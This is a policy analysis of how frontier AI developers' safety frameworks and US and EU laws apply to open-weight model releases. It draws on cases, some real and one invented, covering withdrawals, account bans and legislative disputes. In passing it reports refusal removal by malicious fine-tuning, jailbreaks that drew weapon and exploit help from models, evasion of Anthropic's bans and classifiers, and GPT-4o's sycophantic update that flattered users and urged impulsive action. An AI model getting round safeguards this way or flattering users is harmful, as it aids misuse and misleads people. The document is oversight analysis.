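OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version when it announced that the company's model Astra had reached the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. This serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code.

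Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April, and the company's *Frontier safety* page still listed it as the newest at the end of July. Meta replaced its older framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

Z.ai is the best comparison among developers that mainly publish weights, because its staff helped write the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. That paper proposes practices for such developers in general, so it is weaker evidence of what Z.ai will do than a company policy would be.

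Few developers of leading open-weight models have a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. They include Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which all publish the weights of some models. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are not listed. METR compared older texts, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so other companies may have published policies since.

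### What a dangerous result triggers

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by developing attacks on many well-protected systems without human help.

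OpenAI's release condition for a High model is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, the company also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It can keep that promise because nobody else holds the unfinished model. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update, and the company set out the stronger safeguards in its announcement instead.

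Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a similar rule. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer can carry out this kind of pause without controlling published copies of its models.

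Much of the current policy covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which outsiders may review. In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but a company that published its weights could make the same reporting commitments.

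Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. Each level has its own mitigation approach. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels and a stricter security standard. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed both changes but found that the company still relies on its own judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders.

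Under its older document, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta looked at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The new test is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. This matters for open weights because a new model can hardly be the unique enabler of a scenario if a similar model is already available for download, but it can still contribute substantially.

Meta also reworded its commitment for cases where a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. In the older text, Meta promised to "stop development" and implement a table of measures. The corresponding sentence in the new text mentions only the table.

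The table below groups the commitments by kind and shows how each kind applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. The examples come from the companies' documents and from the Z.ai and Concordia AI paper.

| Commitment | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test abilities before release | Release-time obligation | OpenAI tests every covered model; Meta tests with and without safeguards |
| Build safeguards into the weights | Release-time obligation | OpenAI and Meta use safety training; Tse and colleagues favour filtering the training data |
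| Secure the weights | Release-time obligation, with a control qualifier | OpenAI protects unreleased weights |
| Pause development | Release-time obligation | OpenAI at the Critical level; Anthropic, under conditions that depend on competitors |
| Deploy only if the risk is acceptable | Release condition | OpenAI and Meta |
| Test again later | Continuing obligation without control | OpenAI as testing methods improve; Google DeepMind throughout a model's lifecycle |
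| Follow public evidence of misuse | Continuing obligation without control | OpenAI reviews activity outside its platform; Tse and colleagues suggest checking altered versions |
| Publish reports and invite outside review | Continuing obligation without control | Anthropic's Risk Reports; Meta's Safety & Preparedness Reports |
| Filter requests and answers | Control-dependent obligation | OpenAI blocks unsafe requests; Meta runs guardrails in its products |
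| Vet users | Control-dependent obligation | OpenAI checks identities |
| Ban accounts | Control-dependent obligation | OpenAI blocks users who break its policies |
| Monitor traffic | Control-dependent obligation | OpenAI and Meta use automated systems |
| Contain an incident or withdraw a model | Control-dependent obligation | OpenAI's response teams contain incidents |

Of the 13 kinds of commitment, five are control-dependent, four are release-time obligations, three are continuing obligations without control, and one is a release condition. By comparison, two of the 11 duties in the EU code and one of the 17 in California's law are control-dependent. The comparison is rough because the table counts kinds of commitment and the earlier counts covered individual duties, but the control-dependent share is much larger in the companies' frameworks.

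The table includes both firm promises and measures that a company offers as examples. OpenAI, for instance, can drop one safeguard that depends on control of the weights without violating its framework, as long as the other safeguards are sufficient.

### Commitments that assume a hosted model

OpenAI groups its example safeguards against malicious users under three claims: users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, and only trustworthy people have access. The framework requires at least one of these claims to cover every plausible route to severe harm.

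There are 13 example safeguards under these claims, and three of them sit in the weights:

- training the model to refuse
- filtering or erasing dangerous knowledge
- making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals

Another measure steers the model's internal processing while it runs, but it works only if whoever runs the copy uses it. Five involve monitoring, blocking or investigating users, or passing cases to the police. The last four control who gets access. A developer that publishes its weights to everyone can rely only on the claim that users can't extract the ability, and it can't base that claim on refusals that users can remove.

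OpenAI's suggested ways of checking its safeguards rest on the same assumption. For the first claim, it suggests attacks by testers, public contests for finding jailbreaks, and counts of jailbreaks in earlier deployments, but someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. For monitoring, one proposed measure is how quickly the company patches a newly discovered jailbreak, which for a downloaded copy depends on the person running it.

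A sentence in the security appendix is harder to reconcile with publishing weights. It requires access to "all models" to be strictly limited and protected by strong authentication. OpenAI published gpt-oss under this version of the framework, so the requirement can't apply to published weights. The surrounding text concerns employees' access to the company's systems, which suggests an unstated limit to models that OpenAI controls. The later Frontier Governance Framework makes the limit explicit by referring to "unreleased model weights".

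The assumption has larger consequences for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for a chatbot on OpenAI's servers, where the company can look for networks of accounts spreading the same propaganda. If it published the weights of a covered model, it would lose its preferred protection against one of the four risks that the EU code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has no established pre-release test to fall back on.

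Some of OpenAI's incident procedures still work after a model's weights are published. The company can learn of an incident from the press, regulators, users or activity on other platforms, and its teams can investigate the cause and plan longer-term repairs. The teams also commit to "mitigate and contain" incidents where necessary, but they can contain only what happens on systems they can reach.

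Even OpenAI's internal checks rely on control of the weights. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse that decision. A reversal can end the deployment of a hosted model, but once the company had published a model's weights, the board could stop only later versions.

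Google DeepMind's approach has a similar weakness. The company commits to detecting when a model reaches one of its capability levels at any point in the model's lifecycle, and to preparing plans for reducing the risk when one does. If a model with published weights reached a higher level after release, Google DeepMind could detect this on its own copy, but any plan that relied on its servers would not affect copies held by others.

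Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the company's standards to open releases, controlled API access and closed models. It also describes automated monitoring of live traffic and guardrails in Meta's products, which an open release would lack. The commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, which discusses Meta's earlier framework, lists four of the company's example mitigations: further training of the model, filtering for misuse, screening users against sanctions lists and locations, and staged release. Only the further training is built into the weights. The commentator read Meta as mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. On that reading, releasing weights would be acceptable only for models that don't need the other three protections.

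OpenAI's Preparedness Framework notably lacks an explicit commitment to withdraw a deployed model. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but the framework mentions rollback only for changes to software and infrastructure. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model whether or not it has promised to, so the omission matters little to users of its hosted models. If a future version promised to withdraw any model, it would need an exception for published weights.

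### Where OpenAI's framework provides for open weights

OpenAI addresses open release most directly in its rules for measuring abilities. Its tests should approximate what an attacker could extract from the model, using a version that almost never refuses. The effort should match the access attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should train the model further, since attackers could do the same.

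The framework also treats publishing an existing model's weights as a possible new deployment. When OpenAI decides to publish a model it already hosts, it must assess the model again if the change makes its earlier reports on abilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". This closes the gap that California's law leaves when a developer releases a model in stages.

OpenAI mentions releasing weights once more, among the forms of access it might vary by user. It could give the weights to a trusted research institute while offering everyone else an API. The safeguard would then depend on the institute's trustworthiness and security, since anyone who obtained the files from it could pass them on.

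OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reason for the adjustment may disappear if the competitor corrects or withdraws a hosted system, but it is likely to last if the system is an open-weight model.

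In the compliance document, OpenAI states that it chooses its mitigations with a model's release and distribution strategy in mind. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. When weights are published, one such condition is that someone removes the model's refusals.

### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning, which meant training the model further to make it as harmful as they could.

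They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a programming environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

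The researchers then ran the altered models through OpenAI's tests for severe risks. They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High in both fields, and with those of open-weight models from other developers.

| Comparison | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| With o3, in biology and cybersecurity | Weaker in both |
| With other open-weight models, in biology | Possibly slightly stronger, without a substantial advance |

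OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI reported adopting many of their recommendations.

Under the framework, a developer needs sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model. Because gpt-oss was not High in the test, OpenAI didn't have to show that the model's refusals would survive once other people had the weights. This was a stronger argument than one that relied on refusals, because the test included removing them.

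The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement of o3. The company wrote the thresholds, ran the tests on both models and decided to publish. Outside reviewers can improve a method, but they don't control how the company acts on the results.

A test result also depends on the testers' skill and the techniques available at the time. OpenAI's own framework treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since later tools and training methods may bring out more. OpenAI's researchers were probably more skilled than most attackers, which makes their result more reassuring, but they couldn't use methods that hadn't been invented yet.

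Comparing a model with other open-weight models can let risk accumulate, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, because the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its High threshold, which doesn't change when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework uses California's much lower figures. A model below the High threshold could still help cause a disaster that is catastrophic by California's definition.

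Malicious fine-tuning tests what determined misuse would achieve before release, a question that a host can partly leave until after launch. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models behind an API, because someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before it grows, and the developer can then withdraw the model. Nobody can count on such detection and withdrawal for gpt-oss. Testing in advance gives the developer an estimate of the danger, but it doesn't help the developer notice an error in that estimate or act on copies of the model.

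OpenAI must still reassess its tests as methods improve. If a new training technique took gpt-oss-120b above the High threshold, the company could discover this by testing its own copy and warn the public. The safeguards it requires for High models would come too late for the copies already in use.

The method also becomes less useful as models improve, because it can justify publishing the weights after a weak result, but a strong result is a reason to keep them private. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI offers the model only to vetted customers. Under the same framework, no amount of testing before release would have made it suitable for download unless OpenAI had found a way to keep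 this ability out of the weights.

### Open releases in 2026

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). Meta's framework covered the release because its standards apply to open models. Meta has also committed to explaining its deployment decisions in Safety & Preparedness Reports for its most capable models.

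The first such report, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), concerns an earlier hosted model. Meta concluded that its mitigations and deployment safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That conclusion can't justify publishing the weights of Muse Spark, or those of Muse Glimmer, a different model that runs without Meta's safeguards once people download it. Readers looking for the reasoning behind an open release should check that the tests covered a version without refusals and that the argument doesn't depend on monitoring.

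Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 resembles the gradual deployment to wider groups of users that OpenAI lists among its trust-based safeguards. Z.ai gave up that protection when it published the full weights, so the value of the earlier stages depends on whether it was prepared to stop the release if they went badly.

A framework based on abilities may require little for smaller open models such as Google's Gemma 4. If tests place the model below every Critical Capability Level, the mitigations for those levels don't apply. Outsiders need the test results to check the company's conclusion, but most of the open-weight model families that Paskov and colleagues examined met none of the evaluation practices they looked for. Their survey ended in April 2026, before Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo were released.

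A developer that has published no safety framework may still have tested its model. But if the model is also below the computing thresholds, nothing in Article 55, the state frontier laws or the developer's own published commitments requires it to test for severe risks before uploading the weights.

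## One model taken through the rules when a flaw appears after release

When a developer finds a fault in a model it has already released, it has to apply the EU rules, the state laws and its own framework at the same time. In this invented example, a developer with $600 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold and twenty times the EU one. On day 0 it publishes the weights and opens a paid hosted service that runs the same model. It supplies both in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and it has signed the EU code.

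Day 0 falls in March 2028. Illinois's annual audits will have begun by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the state's framework duty from 1 January 2028. The example assumes that none of the laws change before Day 0.

On day 40 a university researcher writes to tell the developer that the model, when connected to a common laboratory-planning tool, gives a novice serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer, which never tested the model with that tool, repeats her experiment on its own copy the same day and gets the same result. Neither knows of anyone who has misused the model this way.

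| When | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Notify the Commission; adopt a safety framework; test the model; decide whether the risk is acceptable; protect the weights | Publish a framework; review mitigations before deployment; protect unreleased weights; file an ownership disclosure statement in Illinois |
| Day 0 | Have the report to the AI Office, the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary ready | Publish the transparency report, including summaries of the risk assessments |
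| Day 40 | Decide again whether the risk is acceptable; update the report to the AI Office | Do what the published framework promises |
| Later | Update the report at least every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable | Review the framework yearly; undergo the annual audit in Illinois |

The decision about acceptable risk, under Commitment 4 of the EU code, has the greatest effect on what happens later. If the tests had included the laboratory tool, the developer could have launched the hosted service with a filter and kept the weights private. Instead it judged that the model lacked the dangerous ability, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss after trying to bring out such abilities. The developer's judgement was wrong, and while the hosted service still has other protections and the developer can add more, the downloaded copies had few others.

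### Which reporting clocks start on day 40

No incident-reporting deadline starts on day 40. Learning that a model could help someone make a weapon is not one of the four types of critical safety incident in California's act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a similar list for Illinois. The result is probably the same under New York's amended act. The deadlines in the EU code also apply only after a harm or security breach has happened.

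The developer could therefore know for weeks that a downloadable model helps novices make a pathogen without having to tell any of the three states. It may tell them voluntarily, and California law protects an employee who reports the danger. The AI Office should hear sooner, because the finding undermines the report it received on day 0. The developer has a "reasonable time" to update that report, but how many days that allows is open to dispute.

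If the researcher's message had been about an actual attack, the answer would depend on how many people it harmed.

| What the developer learns on day 40 | EU code | Illinois and New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can give dangerous help, with no known misuse | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |
| Someone used the model's help to kill one person | Report by day 50 | No incident report | No incident report |
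| Someone used the model's help to kill more than 50 people | Report by day 50 | Report by day 43 | Report by day 55 |

A single death does not trigger a deadline in the three states because it does not meet their definition of catastrophic risk. In the last case, the 24-hour deadline in California and Illinois would also apply if the incident posed an imminent risk of further deaths or serious injuries.

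The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from the discovery of an incident. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's runs from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. For the hosted service, the difference may be an afternoon spent searching logs. For a downloaded copy, confirmation may have to wait until somebody examines a seized computer, and in Illinois the developer would have to decide whether a call from the police was enough to support a reasonable belief.

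All of this assumes that someone at the company reads the researcher's message. California requires the developer to publish a way to contact it, but doesn't require it to reply. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, then told Moonshot. Neither Mindgard nor CBS News had received a reply from Moonshot when CBS reported the case.

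### What each response can reach

The table lists seven things the developer could do once it has confirmed the flaw, each with the class of the clause that would require it.

| Response | Hosted version | Downloaded copies | Clause | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer describes the flaw and checks its logs for misuse | It describes the flaw without logs | EU Commitment 7; Commitment 9 and the state incident rules if harm has occurred | Continuing obligation without control |
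| Warn users | It can message every customer | It can post a notice and write to the hosts and businesses it knows | Article 53(1)(b), for companies that build on the model | Continuing obligation without control |
| Publish a corrected version | The new version replaces the old one for everyone | Only holders who install it benefit | EU Commitment 5 | Control-dependent obligation for published copies |
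| Filter requests | The filter covers every request | It works only where the operator adds it | EU Commitment 5 | Control-dependent obligation for published copies |
| Ban accounts | The developer cuts off customers it catches | There are no accounts to ban | The developer's own framework | Control-dependent obligation |
| Roll back | Customers return to an older model | Holders keep the version they have | EU Commitment 5, or the developer's own framework | Control-dependent obligation for published copies |
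| Withdraw | The developer closes the service | It closes its download page, and existing copies keep working | EU Commitment 4; Article 93 if the Commission requests it | Control-dependent obligation for published copies |

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, all three states require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the entries that cite the developer's own framework are also legal duties.

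On the hosted service, the developer would probably add a filter first, because that is much faster than retraining the model. Rolling back would be a poor choice because the flaw is in this model's first release, so customers would have to return to the developer's previous model.

Warning people is harder than the table suggests. On the hosted service, the developer can add the filter before describing the flaw, so the description is of little use to an attacker. For downloaded copies, anyone with the weights could learn how to get the dangerous help from a notice that names the laboratory tool, but a hospital or hosting company needs that detail to build its own filter. The developer could send the details privately to the hosts it knows and publish a vaguer notice. California's act would allow something similar if the developer put the finding in a document the act requires, because a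 developer can redact such documents to protect public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions.

A corrected version has a similar limit. It protects a business that wants a safe model, but a person who wants help with a pathogen will keep the old files. If the correction amounts to a substantial modification, the developer must also publish a new transparency report. The states leave the developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

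Under Commitment 4, the developer also has to decide again whether the risk is acceptable, and its answer may differ between the two versions. It might accept the risk of a filtered hosted service but probably not that of the download page, so it would take the page down and ask other sites to remove their copies. If the copies people downloaded in the first 40 days are enough to make the risk unacceptable, the code calls for measures the developer cannot take, even though it may have complied with every American duty.

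The Illinois auditor would examine this response later. The audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and, according to Skadden, keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. A hosted model's life ends when the service closes, but it is unclear when a model's life ends if anyone can keep running it.

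### A rollback and a forced suspension

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a flaw that, like the invented one, the company's tests missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The update had made the model flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

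OpenAI's broad tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good, but its release process had no test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days, which is good evidence that control shortens people's exposure to a fault. It is weaker evidence that control reduces harm, because OpenAI mentions mental health risks but doesn't say how many people the update affected or how badly. Control also explains how the fault spread, since OpenAI could deliver the update to ChatGPT's users within two days.

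Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 even faster in June 2026, but not by choice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learnt of this, it applied export controls to both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that it had to disable the models "abruptly".

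The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day, 19 days after suspending it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

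The suspension shows that the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it completely and at short notice. A developer of published weights could not have obeyed the same order. It is doubtful, though, that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a series published as open weights. Anyone who wanted this help could have used one of those models instead. The comparison is Anthropic's own, however, and the company had an interest in playing the flaw down. Anthropic also says that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that finding does not show what would have happened without the suspension.

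### Account bans for biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. In May 2026 the company's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system.

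The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

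Anthropic's control was also incomplete because the platform reached Claude partly through a service that retains no data, which hid the content of users' requests. A developer that runs its own model but agrees not to keep records gives up some of its ability to detect misuse.

A second researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the best evidence in the report that control reduced the help someone received, although it rests on the company's own estimate. A developer that published its strongest weights could not have steered the researcher towards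 a weaker model.

The classifiers did less in the remaining cases. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption, because the classifier targets known weapons with catastrophic potential rather than new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts in those two cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule it can enforce without proving what the research was for.

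Anthropic did not prevent an attack in any of the five cases. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and says it found no sign that Claude had made an imminent threat worse. It did learn about the research, and could use that knowledge to inform governments and improve its safeguards. An open-weight developer would have had to learn about the projects from published papers or from someone who reported them. Anthropic concludes that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted, a conclusion that suits a company that keeps its weights private.

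In a case from the same report, a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on the customer's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with design and software, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the deployed system.

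### An open release that Microsoft took back

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a set of language models, and deleted them a few hours later. The team apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduced, saying that it was unfamiliar with a new release process, had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (abusive or hateful output) and was completing the test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, so the team's post is the closest thing to a company account.

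At least one hosting company, OctoAI, kept offering the model. It had launched the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" just before the withdrawal, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which invited developers to keep using it. People were still downloading the model more than two years later. On 26 July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page for one re-uploaded copy, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. That figure excludes other copies, and one user or automated system can account for many downloads. The page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution, so Microsoft would have had little legal ground for removing the copies even if it had tried.

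There is no sign that the failed withdrawal hurt anyone. OctoAI had the testing company Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped, and WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on (higher means less toxic). It did slightly worse than the base model on deliberate attacks, but that part had only 50 prompts. Both companies were promoting services they sell, and a toxicity test doesn't measure whether a model helps with weapons. If the missing test had been for dangerous biological abilities, and the model had failed it, Microsoft could still only have deleted its own files and asked other people to delete theirs.

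## Which claims about the burden on open-weight developers hold up

Most complaints about the burden on open-weight developers come from two campaigns. In 2024 investors, open-source groups and large technology companies fought SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. In July 2026 a larger alliance of companies objected to reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Critics still use arguments from the first campaign, although legislators rewrote or dropped many of the clauses that prompted them.

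Five claims about the burden recur. The table shows whether each holds up under the rules as of December 2026, under earlier drafts, and under the companies' own frameworks.

| Claim | EU rules | US state laws | Earlier drafts | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some duties become impossible once the weights are public | Holds for recall and lasting mitigation of systemic-risk models | Does not hold | Held for early versions of SB 1047 | Holds for promises that assume a hosted model |
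| A developer cannot monitor or report incidents without seeing users | Does not hold, on the better reading | Does not hold | Unclear for early versions of SB 1047 | Holds only for promises to monitor traffic |
| Release conditions amount to a ban above some level of capability | Holds for dangerous abilities that no lasting safeguard covers | Does not hold | Held in the same limited way for SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act | Holds in the same limited way |
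| Tests, paperwork and audits cost open developers the most | Does not hold, apart from some extra testing | Does not hold | Not shown for SB 1047 | Does not hold, apart from some extra testing |
| The rules favour companies that host their models | Holds for dangerous models only | Does not hold | Held in part for SB 1047 | Holds for dangerous models only |

### Two campaigns with different targets

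Opponents of SB 1047 objected to particular clauses. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI developers, replied point by point to a letter from Senator Wiener, the bill's author. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open software and models, asked Wiener to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. Companies that mostly host their models disliked the bill too. The Nation (2024) reported that no major AI company supported it, and OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition on 21 August.

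The 2026 letter is much less specific, and the text that Microsoft published on 24 July names no law or clause. Its signatories urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms, but they don't claim that any existing duty is impossible to meet. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed it on 24 July. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly hosted models.

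Anthropic did not sign. In a reply published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy rivals' models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Only the testing proposal would create a general duty for open-weight developers.

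### Shutdown and recall

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and developers that promotes open AI, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that nobody could carry out a shutdown duty for a published model. It said the bill required a control that could halt a model and everything derived from it, but that developers lose control of a model once a third party downloads it. Mark Lemley, a law professor, made the same point in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, calling it "essentially impossible" for open-source developers to track changes and make sure that an off switch works.

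The Alliance was right about the text it was criticising. It asked legislators to limit the duties to cases where developers have control, and the later definition of "full shutdown" did so. Opponents still objected to the shutdown requirement. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned in *Fortune* that it would devastate the open-source community, because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not cover open models that had left the developer's control.

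Andreessen Horowitz had read the definition more closely and still disagreed with Wiener. One version covered "all covered models and covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The firm took "controlled by the developer" to limit only the derivatives, so a developer would have had to be able to stop every copy of its original model. Wiener took it to limit both. His reading is more sensible, because on the firm's reading a developer would have had to be able to stop an untouched download but not a slightly altered one. But the sentence was loosely drafted, and by the firm's account the penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, so developers had reason to want clearer wording.

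The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. That would be a serious objection to a switch built into the weights, but a developer that only has to stop its own servers doesn't need such a switch. The firm's warning that start-ups could suddenly lose a model if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down was better founded. This danger falls on customers of hosted models. Everyone who depended on Claude Fable 5 lost it when Anthropic obeyed the export control order in June 2026, whereas a business with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working.

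Among existing laws, only the EU's contain duties that a developer can't meet after publishing its model's weights, and those duties apply only to systemic-risk models. The state frontier laws have no shutdown or recall duty. Company frameworks contain many promises that a developer can't keep for published weights, but the companies can rewrite them.

A provider knows before it publishes the weights that it cannot recall them, so the duty gives it a reason to keep them private if the model is already known to be dangerous. The claim is stronger when a developer tests a model carefully, publishes it in good faith and then learns of a danger that nobody had found. The developer then cannot fully comply, even though it breached no earlier obligation.

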